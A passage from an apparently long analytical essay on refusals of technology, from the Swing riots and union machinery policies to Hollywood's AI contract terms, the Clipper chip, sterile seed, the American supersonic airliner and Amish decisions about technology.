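That difference could understate the machines' effect on riots, because farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, or overstate it, because something else may have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where farmers adopted the machines. Wheat was the only crop that was profitable to thresh by machine, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil should have had fewer machines. This method assumes that soil affected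 riots only through the machines. Before 1830, parishes with heavy and light soil had been about equally peaceful, which supports that assumption.

Compared with a parish with no heavy soil, a similar parish with nothing else had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If the soil affected riots only through the machines, the effect of one recorded machine was

0.218/0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots

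This estimate is surprisingly large given that the average parish had 0.3 riots, probably because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had a machine advertised. If the records missed eight in nine machines everywhere, each machine actually in use caused about 0.7 riots. So the study gives good evidence that the machines caused unrest, but a much less certain estimate of how much.

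The machines were less likely to provoke riots where labourers had other options. In the half of the country nearest manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, presumably because people could leave for factory work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth regard these two results as only suggestive, since they couldn't use the soil test on the smaller samples.

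The courts passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. Yet the rioters may have achieved more than the Luddites. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in their 1969 history *Captain Swing*, judged the rioters the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because many farmers did not bring the machines back for years. The abstract of an earlier discussion paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where people rioted. This finding needs some caution because the published article does not repeat it. If it is right, the riots protected winter work without handing threshing to anyone else. A farmer who was afraid to use a machine had to hire local men with flails, since nobody abroad could thresh his wheat. But the labourers gained no say over wages or land.

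### Obstruction, competition and control

Once unions were legal, workers could negotiate over machines without breaking them. In *Union Policies and Industrial Management* (1941), the Harvard economist Sumner Slichter distinguished three union policies toward machines. Under obstruction, a union tries to keep the machine out or make it too expensive to use. Under competition, it tries to keep the old method alive beside the machine, usually by accepting lower pay. Under control, it accepts the machine and bargains over who will run it and on what terms.

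Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) had already compared how American unions dealt with four machines: the Linotype, which set type for printing; the stone-planer, which cut building stone; and two kinds of machine that made glass bottles.

| Machine | Labour it saved | Union policy | What happened to the handworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | One operator set as much type as four people | Control | Few lost their trade for good |
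| Stone-planer | One machine did the work of seven or eight people | Obstruction | About half had left the trade by 1915 |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | Relatively little | Control by one union, obstruction by another | Few bottle blowers lost their trade |
| Owens automatic bottle machine | A great deal | Competition, from 1909 | Fell from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924 |

In Chicago, the stonecutters' union agreed with local contractors in 1896 to keep out stone planed elsewhere, which protected both sides from outside competition. In June 1899 the union stopped every planer in the city, leaving more than $100,000 of machinery idle until after a building strike in 1900. But the union was weak nationally and could not stop planers at the quarries. Builders were also turning to concrete and terracotta, which hurt demand for stone.

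Barnett thought that technical and economic facts determined how many people lost their trade, and that unions could change the result only within narrow limits, although the table seems to favour control. The bottle blowers did not ask to run the Owens machine because their skill would obviously be wasted on it. A union's policy therefore depends partly on the machine, so it is hard to tell from four cases how much difference the policy made.

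The semi-automatic bottle machine is a better test because two unions faced the same device. The Glass Bottle Blowers accepted it and won the right to represent its operators, though at lower wages than handworkers earned. The Flint Glass Workers demanded hand rates for machine work, and employers moved the work to non-union factories. The choice of strategy seems to have affected a union's control over the trade more than how many handworkers kept their jobs.

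The Owens machine also concentrated bottle making. The company that controlled the machine licensed it to only a few manufacturers, each specialising in a different kind of bottle, and they built large plants. The bottle blowers' union put up little resistance, so the licences explain the concentration much better than anything the union did.

### The printers who ran the Linotype

Before the Linotype, a printer picked out metal letters one at a time and arranged them by hand. The machine let an operator type the text on a keyboard and cast each line in metal. American and Canadian newspapers began buying it in large numbers in 1893, and by the start of 1904 about 7,500 were in use. Barnett calculated that these could do the work of 36,000 printers setting type by hand.

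In 1888, when fewer than 100 typesetting machines were running, the convention of the International Typographical Union (ITU) voted to recognise them and to seek union operators at hand compositors' pay. The next year it made a rule that only trained printers should run the machines. Local branches opened schools and bought or rented machines for practice. They also accepted lower wages while a member was learning, so that employers had less reason to bring in operators from elsewhere.

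Still, at 15 New York printing offices that installed 293 machines, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968. Older printers who couldn't type fast enough suffered most, and some left the trade. Several branches limited members to five days' work a week so that unemployed printers could have the remaining work.

After 1896, cheaper typesetting led to bigger newspapers and many more books, and this created more work than the machines had removed. The International Typographical Union grew from about 30,000 members in the mid-1890s to more than 45,000 a decade later. Machine operators usually worked eight hours a day, compared with about ten for hand compositors in 1891, and earned at least as much per day. By 1904, more than 92% of the machine workers the union counted were members.

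Part of this success came from the threat to refuse. The union controlled most large newspaper offices, and publishers feared a boycott, which can hurt a newspaper quickly. Samuel Gompers, leader of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union's strength with sparing printers a disaster.

But Barnett found that non-union offices also hired printers to run the machines, although no rule required it. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. A Linotype operator still needed almost everything a compositor knew, and had to apply it faster. Employers therefore lost little by accepting the union's demand. The rule mainly gave printers the chance to prove they were the best people for the job.

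The union had a great deal of say over how printers used typesetting machines but almost none over who made them. Of the 7,129 machines in its territory in January 1904, 6,375 were Linotypes, almost all from one company. That firm's 89% share would alone add nearly 8,000 points to the HHI.

The International Typographical Union (ITU) kept its power as long as setting type required printers' skill. Computers later allowed reporters and clerks to set type without a printer. In 1974 New York's newspaper printers were still powerful enough to get lifetime job guarantees in return for accepting automation, but the guarantees covered only existing workers. The ITU merged into a larger union at the end of 1986.

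### The cigar makers who stayed outside

Cigar makers were once among the best-organised workers in America, and Gompers had been one. Their union, the Cigar Makers' International Union (CMIU), had long distrusted machines. In 1917 a manufacturer began using the first successful machine that made complete cigars from long leaves. Its four operators fed in the tobacco and inspected the cigars.

The union's leaders declined to organise these operators until 1928. The average member was then 64 years old, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s encyclopedia article *Cigar Makers' International Union*. The union also began to allow its label on machine-made cigars, but by 1933 it had only 15,000 members, down from more than 40,000 before the First World War. The industry lost 56,000 jobs between 1921 and 1935, according to the same article.

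Production moved to much larger factories over the same years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics 1931).

| | 1921 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Cigar factories | 14,578 | 7,552 |
| Factories making over 40 million cigars a year | 11 | 35 |
| Their share of output | 15.7% | 49.8% |
| Factories making under 500,000 a year | 13,149 | 6,976 |
| Their share of output | 13.7% | 5.2% |

If the factories in each size class were equally large, the HHI rose from about 32 to about 82. It more than doubled but stayed far below any level that would worry a competition authority. The true figures were higher because some companies owned several factories. Manufacturers also had to lease the machines and pay royalties, which gave the machine's owner power that the HHI doesn't measure.

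The union's policy probably didn't cause the concentration. A manufacturer needed at least two machines, one for the left-hand part of each leaf and one for the right-hand part, and hiring a full-time mechanic made sense only with about eight machines. A workshop with three cigar makers couldn't use them, whatever the union's policy was.

### Skill, product or strategy?

Printers accepted new machines and fared better than cigar makers, but the trades also differed in several other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that acceptance made the difference. The Linotype cut the labour of setting type by about three-quarters, while the cigar machine roughly halved the labour needed for each cigar. That difference doesn't explain the result, because labour saving alone should have left the printers worse off than the cigar makers.

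Skill is a much better explanation. Years of practice making cigars were of little use in placing leaves on a machine, so manufacturers could hire beginners, most of them women, for lower wages. A union rule reserving the machines for cigar makers would have been expensive to follow.

Americans were also reading more, but they were switching from cigars to cigarettes. Cigar production fell from 8.1 billion in 1920 to 5.9 billion in 1930, while cigarette production rose from 47 billion to 124 billion. Cigars that sold for five cents or less doubled their share of output to 61%, which favored the producers with the lowest costs.

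Cigars were also easy to ship, so a manufacturer facing a strike could move production elsewhere. A New York newspaper had to set its type close to its readers and meet a daily deadline, so a strike did immediate damage. According to a history from Rutgers University, New York employers moved production of cheaper cigars to Pennsylvania after a strike, speeding up a shift that had already begun.

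The Amalgamated Tobacco Workers, a rival union, tried the strategy that the CMIU rejected. Around 1920 it set out to organise machine operators, both men and women, but by 1926 it had only about 1,200 members in New York, according to Rutgers. This suggests that the CMIU could not have saved the cigar makers' position just by changing its policy earlier. The evidence is weak, though, because the rival union was small and new, had little money and had to compete with an older one.

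The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that about 17,500 people worked on cigar machines in 1931, more than the entire membership of the Cigar Makers' International Union two years later. If the union had recruited half of them, it could have kept some power to bargain over wages. It could hardly have saved the hand jobs, since the machines had displaced about 21,000 workers by the same estimate.

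Obstruction can work when it has enough political support, as it did for Cuban cigar makers. When large companies began installing machines around 1950, owners of one-room workshops joined protesters who seized 14 town halls. Time's *Cuba Men v Machines* reports that President Carlos Prío Socarrás then restricted machine-made cigars to export. This protected the workshops for as long as the government kept machine-made cigars out of the home market.

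But unions sometimes prefer a few large employers to many small ones. In 1930 the garment workers' union in New York agreed with dress manufacturers to discourage shops with fewer than 12 working machines. The industry's arbitrator explained in an account published by BLS that small newcomers with almost no overheads were driving out established firms. A union can enforce wages more easily in 100 large shops than in 1,000 small ones. A successful bargain can therefore concentrate an industry too, for reasons unrelated to refusing a machine.

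### The West Coast docks in 1960

Dockworkers on America's Pacific coast had unusual power over their work. After a long strike in 1934, they won control of the halls that sent men to each job. By the 1950s their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), enforced rules that limited the weight of each load and required more men than many jobs needed. Sometimes half a gang rested while the other half worked.

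Shipping companies wanted to end these rules and use more machinery. Harry Bridges, the union's president, thought the union could delay the change but not prevent it, and that it should sell the rules while employers would still pay for them. In October 1960 the two sides signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Employers could use smaller gangs and introduce machines as long as they did not make the work unsafe or speed it up unreasonably. In return they paid about $5 million a year, or $29 million in total, into a fund for the workers.

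Employers promised fully registered dockworkers, known as A men, not to lay them off because of machines. If machines left them short of work, the fund would make up part of their pay. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service would receive $7,920, more than a year's earnings for many Americans. Trade grew and kept the union's men busy, so they drew little from the fund for lost pay, and in 1966 the A men shared out what was left.

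Employers gained even more. The economist Paul Hartman estimated that dockworkers handled about 40% more cargo per hour by 1965, and that the companies saved several times what they had paid. The union had sold its rules for much less than they were worth to the companies, though neither side knew in 1960 how quickly shipping containers would spread.

The people who lost most were not fully included in the bargain. Men with partial registration, known as B men, paid dues and did much of the heaviest work but had no guarantee of pay. Casual workers had even less protection. Young people who would once have found work on the docks could no longer get those jobs. Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco dockworker who wrote philosophy, objected that his generation had no right to sell working conditions it had inherited.

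Containers later made the problem much worse, because employers could hire other workers to pack them far from the port. The ILWU struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, partly over who should do that work. On the Atlantic coast, where dockworkers fought containers much harder, New York's union won a guaranteed annual income in the mid-1960s. The two unions began with opposite attitudes to machinery. Both could close a port, which won their members money but did not stop the number of jobs from falling.

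### Hollywood's AI terms

The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 shows unusually clearly what a refusal can add to a negotiation. Before the strike, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) asked for limits on AI. The studios rejected the limits and offered yearly meetings to discuss technology. The writers stopped work on 2 May, and actors joined them in July.

After 148 days the writers won a contract under which AI can't count as a writer, and a studio can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them was generated by AI. It can't require a writer to use AI software, but a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees. The two sides left open whether companies could train AI on old scripts.

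The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, settled in November after 118 days on strike. Under the agreement, studios needed an actor's consent to make a digital replica and had to pay for its use. They did not accept a ban on wholly synthetic performers, but they had to notify the union and bargain if they wanted to replace an actor with one. Some members thought the terms too weak, but 78% voted in favour.

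The writers also wanted higher pay from streaming, and the studios were running out of finished programmes, so the AI terms were part of a larger bargain. The directors' union got some AI protection in June 2023 without striking, though it negotiated while the writers were on strike. Still, the studios' move from offering yearly meetings to accepting binding limits is hard to explain without the writers' strike.

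Merchant compares the Hollywood strikers to the Luddites, but the strikers were much harder to replace. A hosier could find another knitter in the next village, but a studio couldn't finish a series without its cast, and almost every experienced film actor belonged to the union. American law also protected the strike, whereas the Luddites risked hanging.

The 2026 negotiations were far calmer. Writers approved a new contract on 24 April and actors followed on 4 June. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that a walkout never seemed likely. The actors' leaders said the deal protected members against synthetic performers. The subject had become urgent in September 2025, when a production company promoted an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood.

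The 2023 terms therefore survived their first renewal. In SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the union's president, Sean Astin, calls the agreement "a very strong deal" that builds on the gains of 2023. More than 91% of those who voted approved it, but only about 19% of eligible members took part, half the turnout of 2023. The low turnout could mean that members were content or that many had stopped paying attention.

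The threat of a strike may still have worked even though no strike took place. Both sides remembered what they had lost in the 2023 strike, and the union's video game performers had spent almost a year on strike over AI in 2024 and 2025. The studios wanted labour peace enough to ask for a four-year contract instead of the usual three, and SAG-AFTRA agreed only after the studios had improved their offer.

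But the unions were also negotiating in a bad market. The directors ratified their own four-year contract in June, which Ray (2026), in *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*, describes as an attempt to protect jobs during a historic downturn. A studio that is making fewer films loses less from a strike, and its workers have fewer savings to live on. The slump also makes it hard to tell how many jobs the AI terms have saved.

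In October the actors also approved four-year contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*), so most of Hollywood's main agreements run until about 2030. The extra year helped the studios because a union normally can't strike over matters its contract covers until the contract expires. AI video could improve enormously in that time, and the actors will still be relying on wording they agreed to in 2026.

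The contracts also bind only the companies that signed them. They can stop a studio from copying an actor without consent, but they give actors no say over what AI companies build or charge. Someone who makes a film at home with an AI video generator doesn't need the union's agreement or a studio's money. If audiences accept such films, actors could keep every protection they have won and still lose work, much as the cigar makers did when smokers switched to cigarettes.

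## Refusals that stopped a technology or kept control spread out

Hollywood's unions won terms for the use of AI, but in three earlier disputes opponents stopped the product itself. They blocked a government back door in American telephones, sterile seed for farmers and an American supersonic airliner. These cases count heavily against the warning that refusal concentrates control, because no smaller or less scrupulous group took over the technology they rejected.

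### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Blaze (2011) recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T, the American telephone company, announced a device in 1992 that encrypted calls between any two customers who owned one. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T recalled its first model and adopted the NSA's design, and in return the government agreed to buy many of the new devices.

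The alternative, which the government announced in April 1993, was the Clipper chip. It used a strong cipher, but the government kept a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. At the start of a call, the two chips agreed on a new 80-bit "session key". Each chip then refused to decrypt anything until it had received a block of 128 bits from the other, the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). The block had three parts:

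32 bits (the chip's serial number) + 80 bits (the session key, encrypted) + 16 bits (a checksum) = 128 bits

The chip encrypted the session key with its own permanent "unit key", and then encrypted the whole block with a key that all Clipper chips shared. Police who tapped a call would open the block with the shared key and read the serial number. They would take that number to two government agencies, each of which held one share of the unit key. Combining the shares gave

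U = U₁ ⊕ U₂

where ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. One share alone revealed nothing about U. With both, the police could recover the session key and then the conversation.

Other kinds of encryption remained legal in the United States, but American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so a company needed an arms licence to sell it abroad. The government promised that companies could export Clipper products freely, which gave a manufacturer that wanted to sell one model worldwide a good reason to accept the chip.

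Hardly anyone adopted the Clipper chip. Engineers pointed out that criminals would use something else, that thieves would want the database of keys, and that nobody outside the government could check the chip's secret cipher. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a telephone if the US government held the keys to decrypt its calls. In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, 80% of respondents opposed the chip after hearing what it did. AT&T was the only company that made a full product based on it, and each one cost more than $1,000.

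The NSA gave Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a card with a similar chip to experiment with. In 1994 he found that the checksum was too short. It could take only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different values, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the test. A modified device could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The device's owner could then use the NSA's strong cipher with a block that would be useless to the police.

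*The New York Times* put the discovery on its front page. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the design still met its basic objective and that private use was strictly voluntary. But the device worked only when both callers had one, so a voluntary program needed many buyers. If a fraction p of people own the device and everyone calls each other at random, it can protect only p² of all calls. At 10% ownership, that is 1% of calls, so early buyers get little privacy and the police get little access.

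Clipper was defunct by 1996. The export rules lasted longer because consumers could not end them by refusing to buy a product. American companies usually sold foreigners web browsers with keys of only 40 bits, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days. Software companies lobbied for change, and free encryption programs had already spread abroad. In 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption in mass-market products without a special licence. The following year it adopted a new standard cipher, designed by two Belgians who had won an open international competition.

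Blaze doubts that key escrow could have succeeded even with a sound design and a trusting public, because it required a special chip at a time when software could encrypt a message for almost nothing. Price therefore explains much of Clipper's commercial failure, but not why the government never made escrow compulsory. In 1997 a House committee approved a bill that would have required police access to all new American encryption products, and opposition from companies and privacy groups helped stop it.

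Under the original plan, one company would have made the chips under a government licence, using one agency's secret cipher. Today any programmer can use published ciphers for free, so control over the supply of encryption is about as widely spread as it could be, but control over the services that use it is more concentrated. WhatsApp, which encrypts the messages of more than two billion people, belongs to Meta. Its users can keep the company from reading their messages but have no say in how it runs the app.

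The NSA also worked secretly to weaken commercial encryption, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Encryption seems to have hindered the police little at first. Blaze notes that they encountered it in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never kept them from the evidence, though those figures predate the popular encrypted messaging apps.

### Seed that would not grow again

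In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the cotton seed company Delta & Pine Land received a patent on a way to stop farmers from replanting part of their harvest. Breeders would give the plant a gene for a toxin that killed the embryo in its seeds, and a stretch of DNA that blocked the gene. Before selling the seed, the company would soak it in an antibiotic, which activated an enzyme that cut out the block. The farmer's crop would grow normally because the toxin gene switched on only when the new seeds were nearly ripe. The harvest could still be eaten or spun, but its seeds would not sprout.

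A Canadian campaign group, now called ETC Group, named the method "Terminator". In May 1998 Monsanto bid for Delta & Pine Land, which gave the campaign a much more famous target. Halweil's *Monsanto drops the terminator* describes the concern for poor countries, where an estimated 80% of farmers depended on saved seed. In October the main international network of public crop-breeding institutes promised to keep the technology out of its seed.

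The most effective critic, Gordon Conway, did not oppose biotechnology. He was president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which was paying for research on genetically modified rice. In the summer of 1999 he urged Monsanto's board to give up sterile seed, in June according to the company and on 14 July according to Vidal (1999). Graham, in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, thinks Conway's rebuke mattered most, but adds that Monsanto's share price and image were suffering and that the controversy might have scared off potential partners.

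On 4 October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised not to sell any technology that made seed sterile. Monsanto gave up little by promising this. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*, Shapiro (1999) wrote that the company did not yet own such a technology, that it was at least five years from the market and that it might never work commercially. He also left open the possibility of switching off only the trait Monsanto had engineered into the seed, so that farmers could replant the seed but would lose that trait. The president of Canada's National Farmers Union called the news welcome "in a very small sort of way", according to The Western Producer's *Halt on terminator gene gets critics reevaluating*.

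Governments then gave the refusal some official backing. In May 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended that no country approve field trials of such seeds until there was enough scientific data to justify them, or commercial use until governments had assessed the ecological and social effects. People usually call this a moratorium, but it isn't legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. The members reaffirmed it in 2006, after some governments suggested judging each case separately, and it still stands. India and Brazil also have laws against the technology.

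The industry did not lose interest at once. According to GMWatch's *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology*, the International Seed Federation, the industry's trade body, published a paper in favour of the technology in 2003, and one of its authors worked for Monsanto. When Monsanto bought Delta & Pine Land in 2007, it acquired a share in the method it had promised not to use. No company has sold sterile seed of this kind to farmers.

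Seed companies kept much of the same control by legal means. Farmers who buy Monsanto's genetically modified seed sign a contract not to replant the harvest. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, planted soybeans he had bought from a grain elevator. Most of them carried Monsanto's trait, and the company sued him. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Monsanto in 2013. The campaign against sterile seed did not stop the seed industry from becoming more concentrated.

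But a patent is weaker than sterility because it expires and applies only where a government grants and enforces it. Monsanto's last patent on its first weedkiller-tolerant soybeans expired in 2015, and the University of Arkansas released a variety with that trait which farmers could legally save. If the trait had come only in sterile varieties, farmers couldn't have replanted them even after the patent expired. India's seed law lets farmers replant even protected varieties, which they couldn't do if the seed were sterile. So the refusal mainly protected farmers' control over their own use of seed, most of all in countries where Monsanto had the weakest legal rights.

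Supporters of sterile seed had a reasonable argument too. Sterility could have kept engineered genes from spreading through stray seed, which many opponents of genetically modified crops also wanted to prevent, and it might also have encouraged companies to improve crops such as wheat, whose seed farmers often save. We don't know whether the technology would have worked reliably enough to do either.

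### The American supersonic airliner

The United States began a programme in 1963 to build an airliner that could fly faster than sound, the supersonic transport (SST). Boeing won the contract to design it, and the government paid most of the cost. Congressman Jack Brooks told the House in March 1971 that the public's investment would exceed $1 billion (Congressional Record, 1971). The government hoped to recover its money through royalties, but those depended on airlines buying the aircraft.

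A plane flying faster than sound makes a loud boom along its whole route, not just when it passes the speed of sound. At Concorde's cruising height, people could hear the boom across a strip about 50 miles wide. A single flight of 2,500 miles over land would have disturbed up to 125,000 square miles to carry a few hundred passengers. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by making 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

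*The Great Boomdoggle*, a history of the campaign against supersonic airliners, traces it from Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aviation expert who argued against the planes almost alone until 1966, to the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff and his Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. In 1970 a coalition of environmental and other groups took the campaign to Congress. By then opponents also objected to the cost and to possible damage to the atmosphere.

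On 18 March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end the SST's funding, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 15*. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that 17 Republican senators, more than a third of the party's senators, voted against President Richard Nixon's wishes. William Magruder, who ran the programme, saw no sign that private investors would keep it going, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Project Likely to Die After Senate Vote* (1971). The House tried to revive the project in May, but the Senate rejected it again.

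In March 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. Dourado (2023), an economist who thinks the public could have tolerated the sonic booms, calls the rule one of history's "most destructive acts of industrial vandalism". He is right that the rule limited speed rather than noise, so manufacturers had little reason to develop a quieter supersonic plane, which would have been just as illegal.

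Britain and France still built Concorde. Airlines had once held options on 74, but only the two countries' state airlines took any, and 14 entered regular service. The American ban did hurt Concorde. When Braniff offered Concorde flights between Washington and Dallas in 1979, the plane had to stay below the speed of sound. But Pan Am and TWA had given up their options two months before the FAA issued the ban. They may have expected it, since the FAA had proposed the rule in 1970, but Concorde also used several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet.

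Soviet voters couldn't stop their country's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, yet it carried passengers for only about seven months, until June 1978. The Tu-144 had serious technical faults that a Boeing plane might have avoided, but its failure suggests that a supersonic airliner would have struggled even without public opposition.

President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land in June 2025. The agency missed the December deadline and published a proposal the following summer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The ban remains in force until the agency issues a final rule, which it hopes to do by mid-2027.

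The proposed repeal would preserve part of the original refusal. It would let planes exceed the speed of sound only if the pressure of the boom at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, or 18 times that limit. FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) explains that a plane could comply by flying at a speed and height that make the boom bend back up before it reaches the ground. People under the flight path would still be free of loud booms, which is what Shurcliff's league had wanted.

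### Can a few people control something that hardly exists?

On paper, supersonic air travel was highly concentrated. British Airways and Air France had seven Concordes each, so the HHI for operators was 50² + 50² = 5,000. For manufacturers of supersonic airliners still carrying passengers after 1978, it was 10,000, the maximum. These figures alone could lead someone to conclude that refusal had left a very small group in control of the technology.

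Concorde's owners had very little power over anyone, because a traveller who thought the fare too high could cross the Atlantic on dozens of other airlines and arrive a few hours later. If we define the market as transatlantic flights instead of supersonic ones, 14 planes with about 100 seats each barely affect the HHI. A competition authority would ask how many customers would switch if the price rose, and most transatlantic travellers were already flying on other planes.

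The same reasoning applies to Clipper and sterile seed. The NSA completely controlled the Clipper design, but this gave it no power over people who used other encryption. Even if Monsanto had been the only owner of the sterile-seed method, farmers would have been no worse off as long as nobody used it. Concentrated supply of a product gives the company or government that controls it power over people only if they need the product or if the controller can use it against them.

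Military technology can meet the second test even when few people have it. The American ban on supersonic flight covered only civil aircraft, so the armed forces kept their supersonic jets, much as the Tokugawa shogunate kept its guns. The American exemption hardly changed the balance of power, because an airliner would have been no match for a fighter. A ban on a civilian technology that also had great military value would be much more worrying.

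A refused technology can also come back. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up that hopes to begin passenger service around 2029, could be the world's only maker of supersonic airliners if it succeeds. The long ban may have contributed by discouraging others. But Boeing and Airbus came to dominate the market for large ordinary jets without any comparable refusal. If Congress had kept paying Boeing in 1971, Boeing would be the most likely American supplier of supersonic airliners today.

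### What the three refusals had in common

Four conditions could help to explain why these refusals succeeded, but only one of them clearly holds in all three cases.

| Condition | Clipper chip | Sterile seed | American SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents refused a specific design | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| There was an acceptable substitute | Software encryption | Ordinary seed, with patents for the companies | Slower jets |
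| Few decision-makers had to change their minds | Only on export rules | Yes | Yes |
| The product needed the refusers' money or consent | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Opponents of the Clipper chip wanted encrypted telephones without a back door, and many opponents of sterile seed had no objection to other genetically modified crops. Because their demands were narrow, both campaigns could recruit people who liked the broader technology, including an AT&T researcher and the head of a foundation that paid for crop engineering. The SST campaign also began with a specific complaint, sonic booms, but the 1973 rule covered every civil supersonic plane. A broad refusal can therefore stop a technology, but it is less likely to redirect it. Encryption without a back door spread within a few years, while supersonic planes that might be quiet enough for people on the ground are arriving half a century later.

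A substitute was available in every case, though not always to the same people. Callers could use other encryption and travellers could take a jumbo jet, so few had reason to seek the refused product. With sterile seed, the most important substitute was the patents and contracts that already protected much of Monsanto's income, which allowed the company to give up sterility. Demand for the abortion pill, by contrast, continued after the large companies withdrew, because the alternative for many women was surgery.

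A campaign against a project benefits from a small group of decision-makers when the project will go ahead unless the campaign stops it. To save the SST in March 1971, its supporters needed to change the minds of only six House members and three senators. Conway could address all nine members of Monsanto's board in one room. When a project needs everyone's cooperation, a large and scattered group is an obstacle to its promoters. Clipper failed because the government had to persuade thousands of companies and customers, each of which could refuse independently. Its opponents needed to win over a few officials only to change the export rules, which took until 2000.

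The SST depended on taxpayers' money and on permission to fly over people's homes. Most of those people would never have bought a ticket, so a boycott would have been useless, but they could vote. Clipper depended more directly on buyers. Sterile seed fits this condition less well, because the poor farmers with the most to lose bought little from Monsanto. They had influence mainly because people whose approval Monsanto wanted, such as its investors and Conway, took up their cause. Farmers without such allies would probably have had to rely on their governments.

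All three products also had doubtful commercial prospects, which may explain the results as well as any of these conditions do. Clipper was expensive, sterile seed was unproven, and the SST couldn't attract private money. Their promoters had less to lose by giving way than the owner of a profitable product would. Monsanto gave up sterile seed after 18 months of protest, but it spent more than five years in court against Bowman, over damages of $84,456, to defend a patent that was already making money.

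## Communities that adopted technology on their own terms

Unlike Monsanto's critics, who wanted to keep sterile seed off every farm, the Old Order Amish rarely ask outsiders to give anything up. They are Christians, mostly in rural North America, who travel by horse and buggy and decide as congregations which machines their members may use. They are probably the best-known example of a group that adopts technology selectively, so their experience is a good guide to how much control a group can get by choosing carefully, without owning or regulating its suppliers.

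### How an Amish congregation decides

In 2015, more than 300,000 Amish lived in nearly 2,200 church districts, according to *You hold the whole world in your hand* by Steven Nolt, who studies the Amish. Each district has about 16 to 20 households and its own code of conduct, the *Ordnung*, which is almost always unwritten, so one district may allow a device that the next forbids. According to Elizabethtown College, people promise at baptism to obey the code and risk excommunication if they break that promise.

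A decision usually starts when a member tries a new device. The code seldom covers devices that have just appeared, so the member can often use one for months or years while the neighbours watch, until the district either accepts it or asks the member to stop. An Amish deli owner told Michigan Public (2013) that he would love bookkeeping software because balancing his accounts on paper was a pain, but he was following advice to be neither the first nor the last in the neighbourhood to adopt a new technology.

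The Amish care less about whether a device is useful than about what it will do to the community. According to Nolt, they worry mainly that technology makes people independent of each other. An Amish publication says there is hardly anything wrong with a car in itself, but objects that families with cars head off in all directions. Mains electricity is a problem because, with a socket in every room, people can add appliances before anyone has discussed them. Many churches would rather approve an appliance first and then find a battery or gas supply for it.

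Twice a year, before communion, the members of each district review the code. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide alone, but he manages the agenda and can delay a change or ignore one that members are already gradually adopting.

Churches often set conditions on a technology instead of banning it. Many distinguish between using a thing and owning it, so a man may hire a driver but not buy a car. Rules are strictest in schools and homes and loosest on distant building sites.

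This procedure gives the congregation more control over technology use than it gives the individual. A member who votes against a rule still has to follow it, and leaving can mean losing family and friends. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems, a media scholar who spent three years studying Amish settlements in Indiana, warns against seeing them as a utopia, citing strict gender roles and the devastating effects of shunning.

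### The telephone leaves the house

By 1910 some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had home telephones on party lines shared with neighbouring farms. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Amish man's account of a quarrel that followed. Two women were gossiping about a third, who picked up her own receiver and heard them. The quarrel reached the church, and its leaders concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them.

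Some members refused to give up their telephones. The church split, and about a fifth of its members left, though the telephone was only one of the issues. The group that left, later known as the Beachy Amish, attributes the split more to its unwillingness to shun people. It went on to accept tractors, electricity and cars. After the members keenest on modern equipment left, the rest presumably found it easier to agree on strict rules, much as Hirschman would have predicted.

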